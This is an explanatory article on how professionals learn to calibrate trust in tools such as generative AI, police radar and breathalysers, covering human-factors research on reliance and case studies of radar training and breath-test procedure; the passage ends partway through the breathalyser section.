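# How professionals learn when to trust AI tools in high-stakes work

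## What does it mean to trust a tool to the right degree?

Professionals in policing, law and medicine often act on the output of tools they did not build and cannot inspect. A radar gun gives a traffic officer a speed, a breathalyser gives an alcohol reading, and a search engine gives a lawyer a list of cases. Many professionals now also use generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request, such as a chatbot or a program that drafts police reports. These tools are usually right but sometimes wrong, and the person who signs the report or writes the prescription is responsible for the result. That person needs to know where the tool is reliable, where it fails, and how to justify a conclusion that rests partly on its output. Some laws and professional rules now require users to know a tool's limits.

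Research on the problem is older than modern AI. Most of it comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and the early cases were autopilots, factory controllers and computer-based decision aids. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of matching a person's trust to a machine's real ability back to a model Muir published in 1987. They also find that researchers still don't agree on a definition of "appropriate trust". Even so, most later work uses vocabulary from two papers published in 1997 and 2004.

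### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't, so trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on the operator's workload and confidence in doing the job unaided.

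How much people rely on a tool can differ widely from how much they trust it. Students in an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), rated AI as less competent than human experts, citing made-up answers, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it more than on the experts, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person.

In their 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, or acting on output the user should have rejected, and disuse is under-reliance, or neglecting output the user should have used. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators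 rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Automation bias is closely related to misuse and is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking other available evidence.

Parasuraman and Riley point to false alarms as a more ordinary cause of disuse than stubbornness. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs in one case in 1,000, and an alarm detects it every time but also goes off in 5% of harmless cases. Over 1,000 cases the alarm sounds about 51 times, and 50 of those alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right about 98% of the times it sounds, but misses the one dangerous case. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without considering what is left for the human to do. Abuse can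 promote both misuse and disuse, so users are not always to blame for relying on a tool too much or too little.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a tool's capability. The terms are easier to distinguish with an example. A tool produces 200 outputs, 170 right and 30 wrong, so its accuracy is 85%.

Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the tool can do. A user who expects about 85 outputs in 100 to be right has calibrated trust. One who expects 99 overtrusts the tool, and one who expects 50 distrusts it. (Expressing trust as a percentage is a simplification, since questionnaires tend to ask how far a person agrees with a statement about the tool, but it makes the comparison easy to see.)

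Resolution is how finely trust changes when capability changes. If the tool's accuracy drops from 98% to 72% and the user's trust slips only from 86% to 84%, the resolution is poor, because a large change in capability has produced a small change in trust. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust moved substantially with the machine's capability and other people's hardly moved. They also cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest, tentatively, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. General wariness is a poor substitute for resolution. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about AI health information, notes from earlier research that lowering users' trust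 across the board may simply lead them to avoid the tool.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a tool and to particular moments or situations. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some of the tool's functions more than others. With high temporal specificity, they also adjust their trust as the situation changes, for instance when a recording is noisy or a software update alters the tool.

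Suppose 100 of the 200 outputs come from easy tasks, where the tool is 98% accurate and makes two errors, and the other 100 come from hard tasks, where it is 72% accurate and makes 28. A user who trusts the tool 85% throughout matches its average accuracy, but trusts it 13 points too little on the easy tasks and 13 points too much on the hard ones. That user will waste effort checking easy outputs that are nearly always right and will accept too many wrong answers on the hard tasks. The usual test of calibration compares overall trust with overall accuracy, so this user would pass it.

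Labels alone do not seem to produce specific trust. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a "pull-down effect" in its report on a study of fighter pilots and drone swarms, in which an unreliable machine lowers trust in the reliable ones alongside it. The researchers tried to counter the effect by giving the drones different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed, but they found no significant evidence that this influenced the pilots' trust. This is one study, and the researchers call for replication, but it suggests that telling users that two functions differ is not enough.

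### Mental models

Users need a mental model of the tool, a working idea of what it does, when it succeeds and how it fails. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the tool does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and a mental model can draw on all three. When a professional has to decide whether to accept an output, check it or discard it, knowledge of the tool helps only insofar as it separates the outputs likely to be wrong from the rest, so knowledge of the tool's failures is the most useful part.

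Users can find more errors with the same number of checks if they know where a tool is weak. Of the 200 outputs, 15% are wrong, so a user who checks 50 at random will encounter 7.5 errors on average. In the weaker task, 28% are wrong, so using all 50 checks there will turn up 14 on average, nearly twice as many. The user needs to know which task is weaker, but doesn't need to understand the algorithm. Recognising an error when it appears is a separate skill, which the user also needs. Someone who knows that a transcription tool confuses similar drug names will check those names, but a general warning that the tool "can make mistakes" doesn't help them decide what to check.

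There is some evidence that information about how a tool works can get in the way. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which a more transparent system made users worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. The experimenters thought information overload might be the reason. One experiment about what to display on a screen is weak evidence for a general rule, and Lee and See give reasons to think the opposite. People can infer how well a tool performs from how it works, and trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more robust than trust based on one. Someone who understands how a tool works may also foresee a failure that nobody has yet recorded. It is probably worth teaching how a tool works only where that helps people predict failures.

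Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Quantifying Calibration* that pilots and operators of industrial systems learn their equipment's capabilities and limits in training, whereas members of the public often do not know them and sometimes discover them with deadly consequences. A lawyer or doctor who starts using a chatbot is somewhere between these two groups. Their expertise may well help them recognise a bad answer, but they may know no more than anyone else about when the chatbot will give one.

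### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Describing it requires both the acceptance rate, which is the share of correct outputs that a user accepts, and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the user detects.

Suppose a reviewer checks the 200 outputs. The reviewer accepts 165 of the 170 right ones, an acceptance rate of 97%, and catches 12 of the 30 wrong ones, a catch rate of 40%. The reviewer misses the other 18 errors, so about one in ten of the 183 accepted outputs is wrong.

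Neither number means much without the other. A reviewer who accepts everything has an acceptance rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, and one who rejects everything has the reverse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats appropriate reliance as requiring both at once. The rate of agreement with the tool can't replace these two measures. The reviewer above agreed with the tool on 183 of 200 outputs, or 91.5%. A second reviewer who rejects 17 good outputs and catches no errors also agrees on 183, but leaves 30 errors uncorrected instead of 18.

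Researchers know this but do not always measure accordingly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used at least one objective measure of appropriate, over- or under-reliance. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, scoring whether people followed correct advice and refused incorrect advice, as the acceptance and catch rates do. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

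The traditional view has a weakness of its own. A person who accepts a correct output may have judged it well, or may simply have held the same opinion already. Ten of the 22 studies therefore used a method from Schemmer and colleagues, which records the person's own answer before the advice appears and counts only the cases where the two conflict and one of them is right. Suppose the reviewer had done the 200 tasks alone first, with these results:

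| Reviewer alone | Tool | Reviewer's final answer | Cases | What the method calls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 150 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Not counted |

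He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), give the formulas for the two resulting measures. Applied to the table, they come to:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{15}{15+5} = 75\% \qquad \text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{12}{12+8} = 60\%$$

The 97% acceptance rate now looks less impressive, because 150 of the 165 acceptances did not require the reviewer to change their mind. When the tool was right and the reviewer was initially wrong, the reviewer accepted the tool's answer three times in four. The 40% catch rate looks a little better, because the reviewer was initially wrong in ten of the 18 uncaught errors, although those ten matter as much to a court or a patient as the others.

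Bo, Wan and Anderson applied the method to chatbot advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), but what counts as good reliance there depends on the task. When people estimate a number, wrong advice can still be closer to the truth than their own guess, and following it then counts as good reliance. On multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, however, every wrong answer is equally wrong.

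All these measures require someone to know which outputs are correct. In the example, a workplace would know that the reviewer passed 183 outputs and stopped 17, but not which 30 were wrong. The before-and-after method also requires professionals to make a judgement before they see the AI's output, which they usually haven't done when they open a ready-made draft. Raees and Papangelis add that 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, and that the measures suit accept-or-reject decisions better than generated text, which often has no single right version. The experimental literature therefore has good definitions but little data on professionals.

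### Is trust the right target?

If the harm comes from how people behave, one could leave trust out altogether, and considerable evidence supports doing so. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected the published correlations between how much people said they trusted automation and how much they depended on it. The weighted average was .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from -.23 to .71, and the highest came from six people. A later review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that when experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

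In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), eighty online participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants' readiness to switch to the aid's answer followed its accuracy, but their trust ratings, taken every ten trials, stayed flat, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. That change was small. The two groups' trends differed significantly from each other, but neither trend was significant by itself. Part of the effect may also come from the mix of cases, because an accurate aid mostly contradicts people when they are wrong, and they may be less sure of themselves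 then.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) likewise reports that when people's trust in AI falls, their reliance on it does not consistently fall to match. However, only one of the six studies reviewed deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next.

Another criticism is that much research on calibrated trust never measured trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers define trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way, by counting how often users agree with the AI. A typical study varies how trustworthy the system is, records reliance, and reports the result as a finding about trust.

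Both objections hold against the common practice of using a trust questionnaire to certify that someone uses a tool well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, also concludes that neither a high nor a low trust score can certify this. The objections are weaker against the idea that trust is worth teaching. Patton's correlations compare people with one another, so they test whether more trusting people depend on machines more. Calibration is about how one person's trust changes with the tool. Two users could differ in their general level of trust, rely on the tool equally often, and each still rely on it more for the task they trust it with more. A correlation across people would miss this link between each user's trust and reliance.

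The size of the correlation also depends on what the questionnaire measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), ratings of an AI system correlated at .425 with following its advice, nearly three times Patton's average. Its scales covered intentions as well as beliefs, and intentions are one step closer to action in Lee and See's chain. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, tested several dimensions of trust and found that only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly. Trust in competence is also the dimension that training on a tool's strengths and failures would be expected to change.

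Trust may matter most for its effect on whether people check a tool's output. Patton found that people who trusted automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of -.31, but this is weak evidence because the figure averages only three correlations, from samples of 35 and six people. A participant in the experiment on varied explanations described the same link: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". When the output is right, a reviewer who checked it and a reviewer who didn't both score as having accepted it, so the difference shows only when the output is wrong. Researchers should therefore measure checking directly, but an instructor who wants people to check the right things next month has to work on what they expect of the tool today.

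Benk and Sokol's deeper objection, which is harder to meet, is that warranted trust in a tool can still lead to a bad decision if the user asks the wrong question. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Trust in the tool was warranted, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. Calibration presupposes a correct answer, a stable standard and a settled question. In a large-world problem any of these may be missing, and the user may need help choosing a strategy or working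 out the goals before any recommendation is worth accepting or rejecting.

They consider the reply that calibration merely needs a better formal theory. They answer that the available theory assumes known values and an optimal benchmark, so it works only once someone has settled the problem. They claim that the field applies calibration outside its proper range without checking whether its assumptions hold, but they do not say that trust is irrelevant.

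Professional work contains both sorts of problem, often in the same document. The cases cited in a draft brief either exist or don't, and the dose in a discharge summary either matches the chart or doesn't. For these problems, calibrated trust is a reasonable aim and the catch rate is a reasonable test. But a reviewer who catches every false citation could still file the wrong argument. There is no answer key for scoring the tool on which theory of the case to argue, or on whether the patient would be better off at home.

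## How did police officers learn what a radar gun gets wrong?

Police radar is one of the simpler cases of a profession correcting its trust in a tool, because a car either was or wasn't speeding. According to *Speed-Measuring Device Operator Training* (2018), a model police course from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), American police began measuring speed with radar in 1947 and could do so from a moving patrol car from 1972. Courts and drivers mostly accepted the readings. Then in 1979 a Florida judge excluded radar evidence from a group of speeding cases, and NHTSA urged every state to teach officers how a working radar can show a wrong speed.

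### How radar gets a speed wrong

A radar unit sends out a radio wave and picks up the part that bounces back. The wave returns at a higher frequency if the unit and the reflecting object are getting closer, and at a lower one if they are moving apart. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a train's whistle drop in pitch as the train goes by. For one common radar band, NHTSA gives the conversion as 31.4 cycles per second for each mile per hour. A car approaching a parked patrol car at 70 mph shifts the frequency by about 2,200 cycles per second.

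The unit measures only how fast the distance between it and the car is changing. If the car's path is at an angle θ to the line between them, that distance changes more slowly than the car travels:

$$\text{displayed speed} = \text{true speed} \times \cos\theta$$

A radar gun misreads a car's speed when it is aimed at an angle to the car's path, an error called the cosine effect. At 20 degrees, a car doing 70 mph reads about 66. At 10 degrees the error is only about 1.5%, and when the patrol car is parked it always favours the driver. It can still mislead the officer, because the angle grows as the car draws near, so the reading falls and the driver seems to be braking.

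Moving radar has a worse problem. It has to measure two speeds and subtract one from the other:

$$\text{target speed} = \text{closing speed} - \text{patrol speed}$$

The closing speed comes from the wave that bounces off the oncoming car, and the patrol speed comes from the wave that bounces off the road ahead. If both cars are doing 55 mph, the closing speed is 110, and the radar subtracts 55 to get the oncoming car's correct speed, 55. A large truck moving at 15 mph ahead of the patrol car can cause an error called shadowing. The truck may reflect the wave more strongly than the road does, and the radar then uses the speed at which the patrol car is gaining on the truck, 40 mph, as the patrol speed. It subtracts 40 from 110 and displays 70 for a driver who was doing 55.

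The radar isn't broken when this happens. It has measured both frequencies and done the arithmetic correctly, so the routine function tests won't reveal the problem. In the main test, the officer strikes a tuning fork in front of the antenna and checks that the display is within 1 mph of the fork's certified speed. A unit can pass and still make this error with a truck ten minutes later. The officer can see the error by comparing the two readings of the patrol car's speed, which are 40 mph on the radar and 55 mph on the speedometer.

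An officer can also get a correct speed for the wrong car. A beam with an 18-degree spread is about 80 feet wide at 250 feet and 320 feet wide at 1,000 feet, far wider than the road. The unit normally displays the speed of the vehicle with the strongest reflection, which depends mostly on how near and how large each vehicle is. Aiming the antenna at a car therefore doesn't guarantee a reading from it.

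### The Dade County hearing

Officers had little chance to learn about radar's errors in training. *Police Traffic Radar*, a 1980 NHTSA issue paper, reported that each police agency set its own training, usually with the manufacturer's help, and that it lasted from less than one hour to several days. In many cases, it covered only how to set up, test and operate the device. The paper said that "all too often" the lack of detailed training on radar's errors had led officers to believe that it was infallible. It cited no survey of officers, so it's unclear how common this belief was.

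Courts had not required more. In *Honeycutt v. Commonwealth* (1966), which the federal course still teaches, the Kentucky Court of Appeals said an operator must be able to set up, test and read the device, and thought a few hours of instruction would normally be enough.

In April 1979, Judge Alfred Nesbitt of the Dade County court in Florida heard nine days of testimony from experts on both sides. He had to decide whether current radar devices were reliable enough to serve as evidence and whether officers were adequately trained to use them. The hearing became famous for a tree that radar had clocked at over 80 mph and a house it had clocked at 28 mph. NHTSA attributes these readings to interference combined with improper operation. When no vehicle is in the beam, some units automatically increase their sensitivity until they register stray signals.

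The North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *Police Traffic Radar* (1980), a state report with the same title as the federal paper, reprints the judge's order. The order followed more than 2,000 pages of testimony and argument and 33 exhibits. The argument was over a long list of errors in use, including the cosine effect, shadowing, interference from fans and radios, bad mounting, and confusion over which vehicle the radar had measured. Nobody had disputed the Doppler principle. Nesbitt accepted that some of these errors were minor and that more of them affected moving radar than stationary radar.

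The state's witnesses denied that the errors were a problem, but they assumed that adequately trained officers would recognise a bad reading and not write the ticket. A defence expert, Dr. Nichols, had said that adequate training would involve intensive work in the classroom and in the field, with written exams and an instructor independent of the manufacturer. Nesbitt observed that no such programme seemed to exist. Nichols also appeared to think that even such training would only reduce the errors. The judge ruled that the reliability of the devices "as used in their present modes" had not been established beyond reasonable doubt, and excluded the readings.

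The ruling came from one county court, and NHTSA noted that later decisions in New Jersey and Hawaii generally upheld radar. But the ruling exposed a gap in the case for radar, because its defenders were relying on a skill they had not shown that officers had.

### What the 1980 tests found

NHTSA asked the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, to test the six models named in the hearing, and published the results with its issue paper. The engineers had seven units, one or two of each model, which they labeled A to G. After checking the units in the laboratory, they installed them in vehicles and drove them on a straight 1.8-mile stretch of highway and on a farm road beside power lines. They tried to provoke the errors that witnesses had described in Florida.

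| What the engineers did | Units that gave false readings | Precaution for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Drove near trucks in moving mode (shadowing) | 6 of 7 | Compare the radar's patrol speed with the speedometer |
| Sped up or slowed down suddenly (batching) | 3 of 7 | Hold a steady speed while measuring |
| Swept the antenna across the unit's own display | All 5 two-piece units | Mount the display outside the beam |
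| Pointed the antenna at a heater or air-conditioner fan | 5 of 7, but only with no vehicle in the beam | Mount the antenna facing away from the fans |
| Transmitted on a citizens' band radio in the same vehicle | 5 of the 6 tested | Don't transmit while measuring |
| Transmitted on a 100-watt police radio in another vehicle | 3 of 7, within 30 feet | Don't transmit while measuring |

Some of the shadowing errors were large. With the patrol car doing 35 mph, unit F showed a patrol speed of 20 and a target speed of 76. Those add up to a closing speed of 96, so the oncoming car was really doing about 61. When large trucks overtook the patrol car, the patrol speed displayed by unit F dropped about one time in five. Unit D had shadowing errors with most trucks, large or small, while unit G had none. An officer who had learned from using one radar that shadowing was nothing to worry about might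 have been badly wrong about the next. Batching errors were smaller, between 2 and 5 mph.

The engineers saw no errors from heat, from the power lines, or from aiming the radar backwards and reading it in a mirror. They also reported none from the cosine effect or the automatic lock, which freezes the display when a reading passes a preset speed. The evidence on these last two is weak, because the engineers did not test either one separately and only noticed no false readings during the road tests.

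They warned against judging a manufacturer's whole product line by one or two units, or using the results to rank the models. We also can't infer from the results how often these errors occurred in ordinary police work, because the engineers were trying to cause them.

NHTSA summarised the tests as showing that radar is reliable in the hands of "skilled and knowledgeable operators", but the engineers who ran them wrote only that it *appeared* that operators could avoid the errors. They said their advice came from experience gained while running the tests, and that they had not studied how far an operator who knew about the errors could avoid them. The tests confirmed that the errors were real and gave officers a sign to look for in each case. The state's witnesses in Dade County had relied on trained officers spotting the errors, and the tests left open whether officers would do so.

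### The federal remedy

NHTSA had begun work before the hearing. It arranged for the Bureau to write performance standards for speed-measuring devices in August 1977, and it awarded a contract for a model training course in September 1978. In the 1980 issue paper, NHTSA set out the course as a sequence:

1. The officer takes 24 hours of classroom instruction, in eight units that cover the physics, the law and the model of radar that the officer's own agency uses.
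2. The officer passes a written exam.
3. The officer completes at least 16 hours of supervised practice in the field.
4. The officer demonstrates competence under real conditions. Only then does the state certify the officer to take enforcement action on radar evidence.
5. The officer recertifies every one to three years.

NHTSA also urged states to buy only models that met the Bureau's performance standards, and planned to publish a list of models that agencies could buy with federal highway safety money. It wanted agencies to test each unit's accuracy at least once a year and to keep maintenance records that a court could examine. It recommended that judges and prosecutors take the course too, since they decide how much weight to give a reading.

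NHTSA's lesson plan for instructors, *Basic Training Program in RADAR Speed Measurement*, gives two reasons for teaching officers some theory. Officers need enough confidence in the equipment to use it, and they need to know what limits its accuracy so that they can adopt procedures that avoid those limits. The course was therefore meant to prevent both under-reliance and over-reliance. It ended with a moot court, in which trainees testified about a sample case and faced cross-examination. By 1987 the Illinois Division of State Troopers had its own 166-page course manual, *Basic Training in Speed Measurement*.

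The 2018 version of the federal course keeps most of these parts but sets fewer minimums. The timetable in NHTSA's *Speed Measuring Device Operator Training Administrator's Guide* (2018) adds up to about nine hours of class for an officer learning only radar, including the written test, compared with 24 hours in 1980. NHTSA allows two and a half to three days for the full course, which also covers lidar, the laser equivalent of radar. The guide recommends a pass mark of 80% and lets each jurisdiction set the amount of field practice. Instead of recertification at fixed intervals, it advises refresher training where necessary, especially after long gaps in using a device.

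The longest session in the timetable, at 85 minutes, covers errors. The course lists roughly thirty effects, which leaves under three minutes for each. But instructors can demonstrate many of them by whistling at the antenna, pointing it at a fluorescent light or transmitting on a handheld radio beside it.

The course also teaches officers to test a reading as they take it. Some moving radars can measure a car travelling in the same direction as the patrol car, but the officer has to set the unit for whether that car is faster or slower. With the wrong setting, the radar in a patrol car doing 50 mph can show 70 for a car doing 30. To check the setting, the officer gently changes the patrol car's speed. The target speed on the display should stay the same, but if the setting is wrong it changes by 2 mph for every 1 mph change in the patrol car's speed. An officer who is still in doubt should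 not issue a citation.

### What states require now

State requirements vary. California's are close to the 1980 model. *Operator Training* (2025), a chapter of the California Highway Patrol's radar manual, requires 24 hours of supervised training and a score of at least 80% on the written exam. Officers must also estimate the speeds of ten vehicles by eye, five from a parked car and five from a moving one, to within 5 mph. Those who fall short keep practising and may not enforce speed limits until they pass. Officers don't have to recertify each year, though they can take an online refresher. Poole's *Radar / Lidar Operator* (2018) sets out shorter training, an eight-hour elective on radar and lidar for Arkansas's basic police course.

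In Florida, a radar reading is inadmissible unless the officer has completed the state's radar course and has independently judged by eye that the vehicle was speeding, according to the statute reproduced in *Florida Traffic Law for Radar Speed Measuring* on the Jacksonville Criminal Defense Lawyer Blog. Conditions must also allow the officer to assign the speed clearly to one vehicle, and the radar must not have a working automatic lock or audio alarm. North Carolina's courts already treated radar much like breath tests, admitting a result once the prosecution had shown that the operator was qualified and the instrument accurate.

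In Oregon, the state's police training agency, DPSST, gives trainees a workbook of exercises for producing the errors themselves, supervised by an instructor or a certified operator. They drive at 50 mph and turn the antenna away from the road ahead ten degrees at a time, writing down each reading. By the cosine formula, the display should fall to about 47 at 20 degrees, 25 at 60 degrees and zero at 90. They overtake a bus or a truck to try to cause shadowing, then record whether the target speed was too high or too low and explain why. They also sweep the antenna across the display and search the inside of the car for anything that produces a ghost reading. DPSST's *Certificate of Completion* (2026) credits the radar exercises as ten hours and the lidar exercises as six, and trainees have a year after the class to finish them.

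Someone who has done these exercises knows what each failure looks like on the officer's own equipment. A lecture could convey the same facts, but it would not give the trainee practice in recognising the error when it appears. (Whether this kind of practice works better than instruction alone is a question for experiments on training.)

### Why the officer estimates the speed first

In radar training, officers learn to judge a car's speed by eye before they look at the display. NHTSA's 2018 course uses the term "tracking history" for the full sequence of checks. The officer picks out the vehicle, estimates its speed and distance, and notes the surroundings. The officer then listens to the radar's audio tone, which rises with speed and turns scratchy when the signal is poor. Finally, the officer checks that the displayed speed is steady and reasonably close to the estimate.

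The practice is older than the Dade County ruling. A North Carolina Highway Patrol bulletin from December 1978, reprinted by the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission, told troopers to form an opinion of a vehicle's speed independently of the radar. If the reading did not roughly agree with that opinion, they were to take no enforcement action. The state's courts likewise heard what the officer saw first, then admitted the radar reading to support it. The commission remarked that most people evidently believed officers relied on the radar first.

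In training, officers get feedback on their speed estimates. In Oregon's workbook, trainees record their estimate, the actual speed and the difference for 15 vehicles in each mode, then calculate their average error. They learn the actual speed seconds after making each estimate. Officers on patrol don't get this kind of feedback about the radar's errors. If the radar shows 70 for a car that was doing 55 and the driver pays the fine, no one tells the officer that the reading was wrong.

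On the road, the officer's own estimate provides separate evidence of a car's speed. An officer who first saw 70 on the display could easily "see" a car doing 70, and the estimate would then add nothing to the radar reading. The experiments described earlier have people record their own answer before they see the AI's for much the same reason. This risk also explains the distrust of automatic locks and alarms, which draw the officer's attention to a number before the officer has watched the car. The Bureau's engineers also pointed out that a lock can freeze a momentary stray reading.

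The officer's estimate is only a coarse check on the radar, though. An officer who can judge speed to within 5 mph will probably notice a 15 mph shadowing error and will certainly notice if the radar shows a tree speeding. The same officer would not notice a cosine error of 4 mph or a batching error of 3 mph, and such a small error can matter if the driver was near the limit. The estimate is also not wholly independent of the radar, because trainees usually learn to estimate speed by comparing their guesses with a radar or lidar reading. For this reason, the guide for the 2018 course forbids instructors to demonstrate accurate measurement with a device that has failed its checks. The written log is used in training but not on patrol, where a court generally has only the officer's word that the estimate came before the reading.

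### Did the training reduce errors?

When NHTSA recommended the course in 1980, it had no measurement of how the course affected errors. The Bureau had not studied the question, and neither the issue paper nor the 2018 administrator's guide gives a rate of wrong readings for officers with or without training. Agencies do measure whether officers pass a written test, can operate the device and can estimate speeds by eye. These are reasonable requirements, but they don't measure how often officers catch false readings.

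Even so, the case for the training is stronger than it would be for a tool whose failures are poorly understood. Given the physics, comparing the radar's patrol speed with the speedometer will almost certainly expose a large shadowing error. It is uncertain how often officers make that comparison at the end of a shift, in traffic, after a thousand correct readings, and a certificate earned years earlier is weak evidence that they do.

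Researchers could test whether the training worked by driving cars at known speeds past trained and untrained officers, with a slow truck ahead of the patrol car on some runs, and counting how many false readings each group accepted and how many correct ones it rejected. A fall in wrongful tickets after 1980 would be less informative, even with a reliable count, because the equipment was also changing, and radars are now less likely to make some of the errors that officers once had to learn to catch. NHTSA says that current radars no longer suffer from batching, and that some can blank the display when the patrol and target speeds are identical, a sign of another known error. NHTSA's *Speed Measuring Device Operator Training Glossary* also describes a list of models that have passed federal laboratory tests.

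## Must a breathalyser operator understand the machine?

An officer with a radar gun can also judge a car's speed by eye, but an officer giving a breath test has no comparable check on the machine. Although the officer may well see that a driver is drunk, nobody can tell by looking whether the driver's blood alcohol is 0.07 or 0.09 grams per 100 millilitres of blood. The usual American limit for drivers is 0.08. Until 1992, Tennessee required operators to know the science behind the machine. Later cases in Massachusetts, Delaware and Ireland show what courts have to rely on instead of the operator's knowledge.

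### From breath to blood

Evidential breath testers, the machines whose results go to court, detect alcohol in one of two ways. In the Intoxilyzer 9000, which Miller (2025), in *State of Delaware v. Lambert A. Brown*, describes at length, the driver blows into a chamber with an infrared light at one end and a detector at the other. Alcohol absorbs some of the light, so the more alcohol there is in the breath, the less light reaches the detector. The Beer-Lambert law relates the two:

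$$\log_{10}\frac{I_0}{I} = \varepsilon\, c\, L$$

Here $I_0$ is the light that reaches the detector through clean air, and $I$ is the light that reaches it through the breath. The manufacturer knows the length of the light's path, $L$, and how strongly alcohol absorbs light of that wavelength, $\varepsilon$, so only the concentration, $c$, is left to solve for. Acetone, which the human body produces, can register as alcohol on some machines. The Intoxilyzer 9000 has four detectors, partly to distinguish acetone from alcohol.

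The other method uses a fuel cell. *State of Tennessee v. Jon Michael Johnson* (Witt, 2015) summarises testimony about how it works from the manufacturer of one such machine. The cell is a porous disc about the size of a US quarter, soaked in acid, with platinum on both sides. Alcohol oxidises on the surface and produces an electric current in proportion to the amount of alcohol.

Both methods measure alcohol in breath, so someone has to convert the result to a blood level. Birch (1999), in *State of Tennessee v. Jerry Wayne Edison*, quotes the usual convention, which is that 210 litres of deep lung air contain about as much alcohol as 100 cubic centimetres of blood. That is a ratio of 2,100 to 1. But the true ratio varies from person to person, and a driver whose ratio is lower than 2,100 gets a reading that is too high:

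$$\text{reading} = \text{blood alcohol} \times \frac{2{,}100}{\text{true ratio}}$$

Suppose a driver has a true ratio of 1,750 and a blood alcohol of 0.07, which is under the limit. The machine will show 0.07 × 2,100 / 1,750 = 0.084, which is over it. The error can also favour the driver. Someone with a ratio of 2,400 and a blood alcohol of 0.09 will read 0.079.

How much this matters depends on how the law defines the offence. Ireland sets its limit in breath alcohol, at 22 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, so an Irish court doesn't need to convert the reading to a blood alcohol level. The definition Birch quotes treats 0.10 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath as equivalent to 0.10 grams per 100 cubic centimetres of blood. Under a law like that, our first driver is over the limit by one measure and under it by the other.

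### What each step of the test is for

Delaware's procedure for the Intoxilyzer 9000 is a good example of how operators and machines divide the work. Most steps guard against a particular error:

| Step | Error it guards against | Who or what makes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the operator's card | A test by someone without certification | Machine |
| Run internal diagnostics | Faulty power, temperature or electronics | Machine |
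| Watch the driver for 20 minutes | Alcohol in the mouth | Officer (the machine only keeps time) |
| Ask about dentures | Alcohol trapped under them | Officer |
| Pump clean air through before and after each sample | Alcohol left over from an earlier sample | Machine, which must read 0.000 |
| Measure a gas with a known value of 0.08, before and after the driver's samples | Drift in the calibration | Machine |
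| Explain how to blow, and get a long enough breath | Air from the mouth and throat, which reads lower than lung air | Officer explains, machine rejects weak samples |
| Take a second sample two minutes later | A one-off error | Machine, which needs the two to agree within 0.02 |

The machine also aborts the test if it detects acetone or radio interference. If both samples are valid, the lower one becomes the result.

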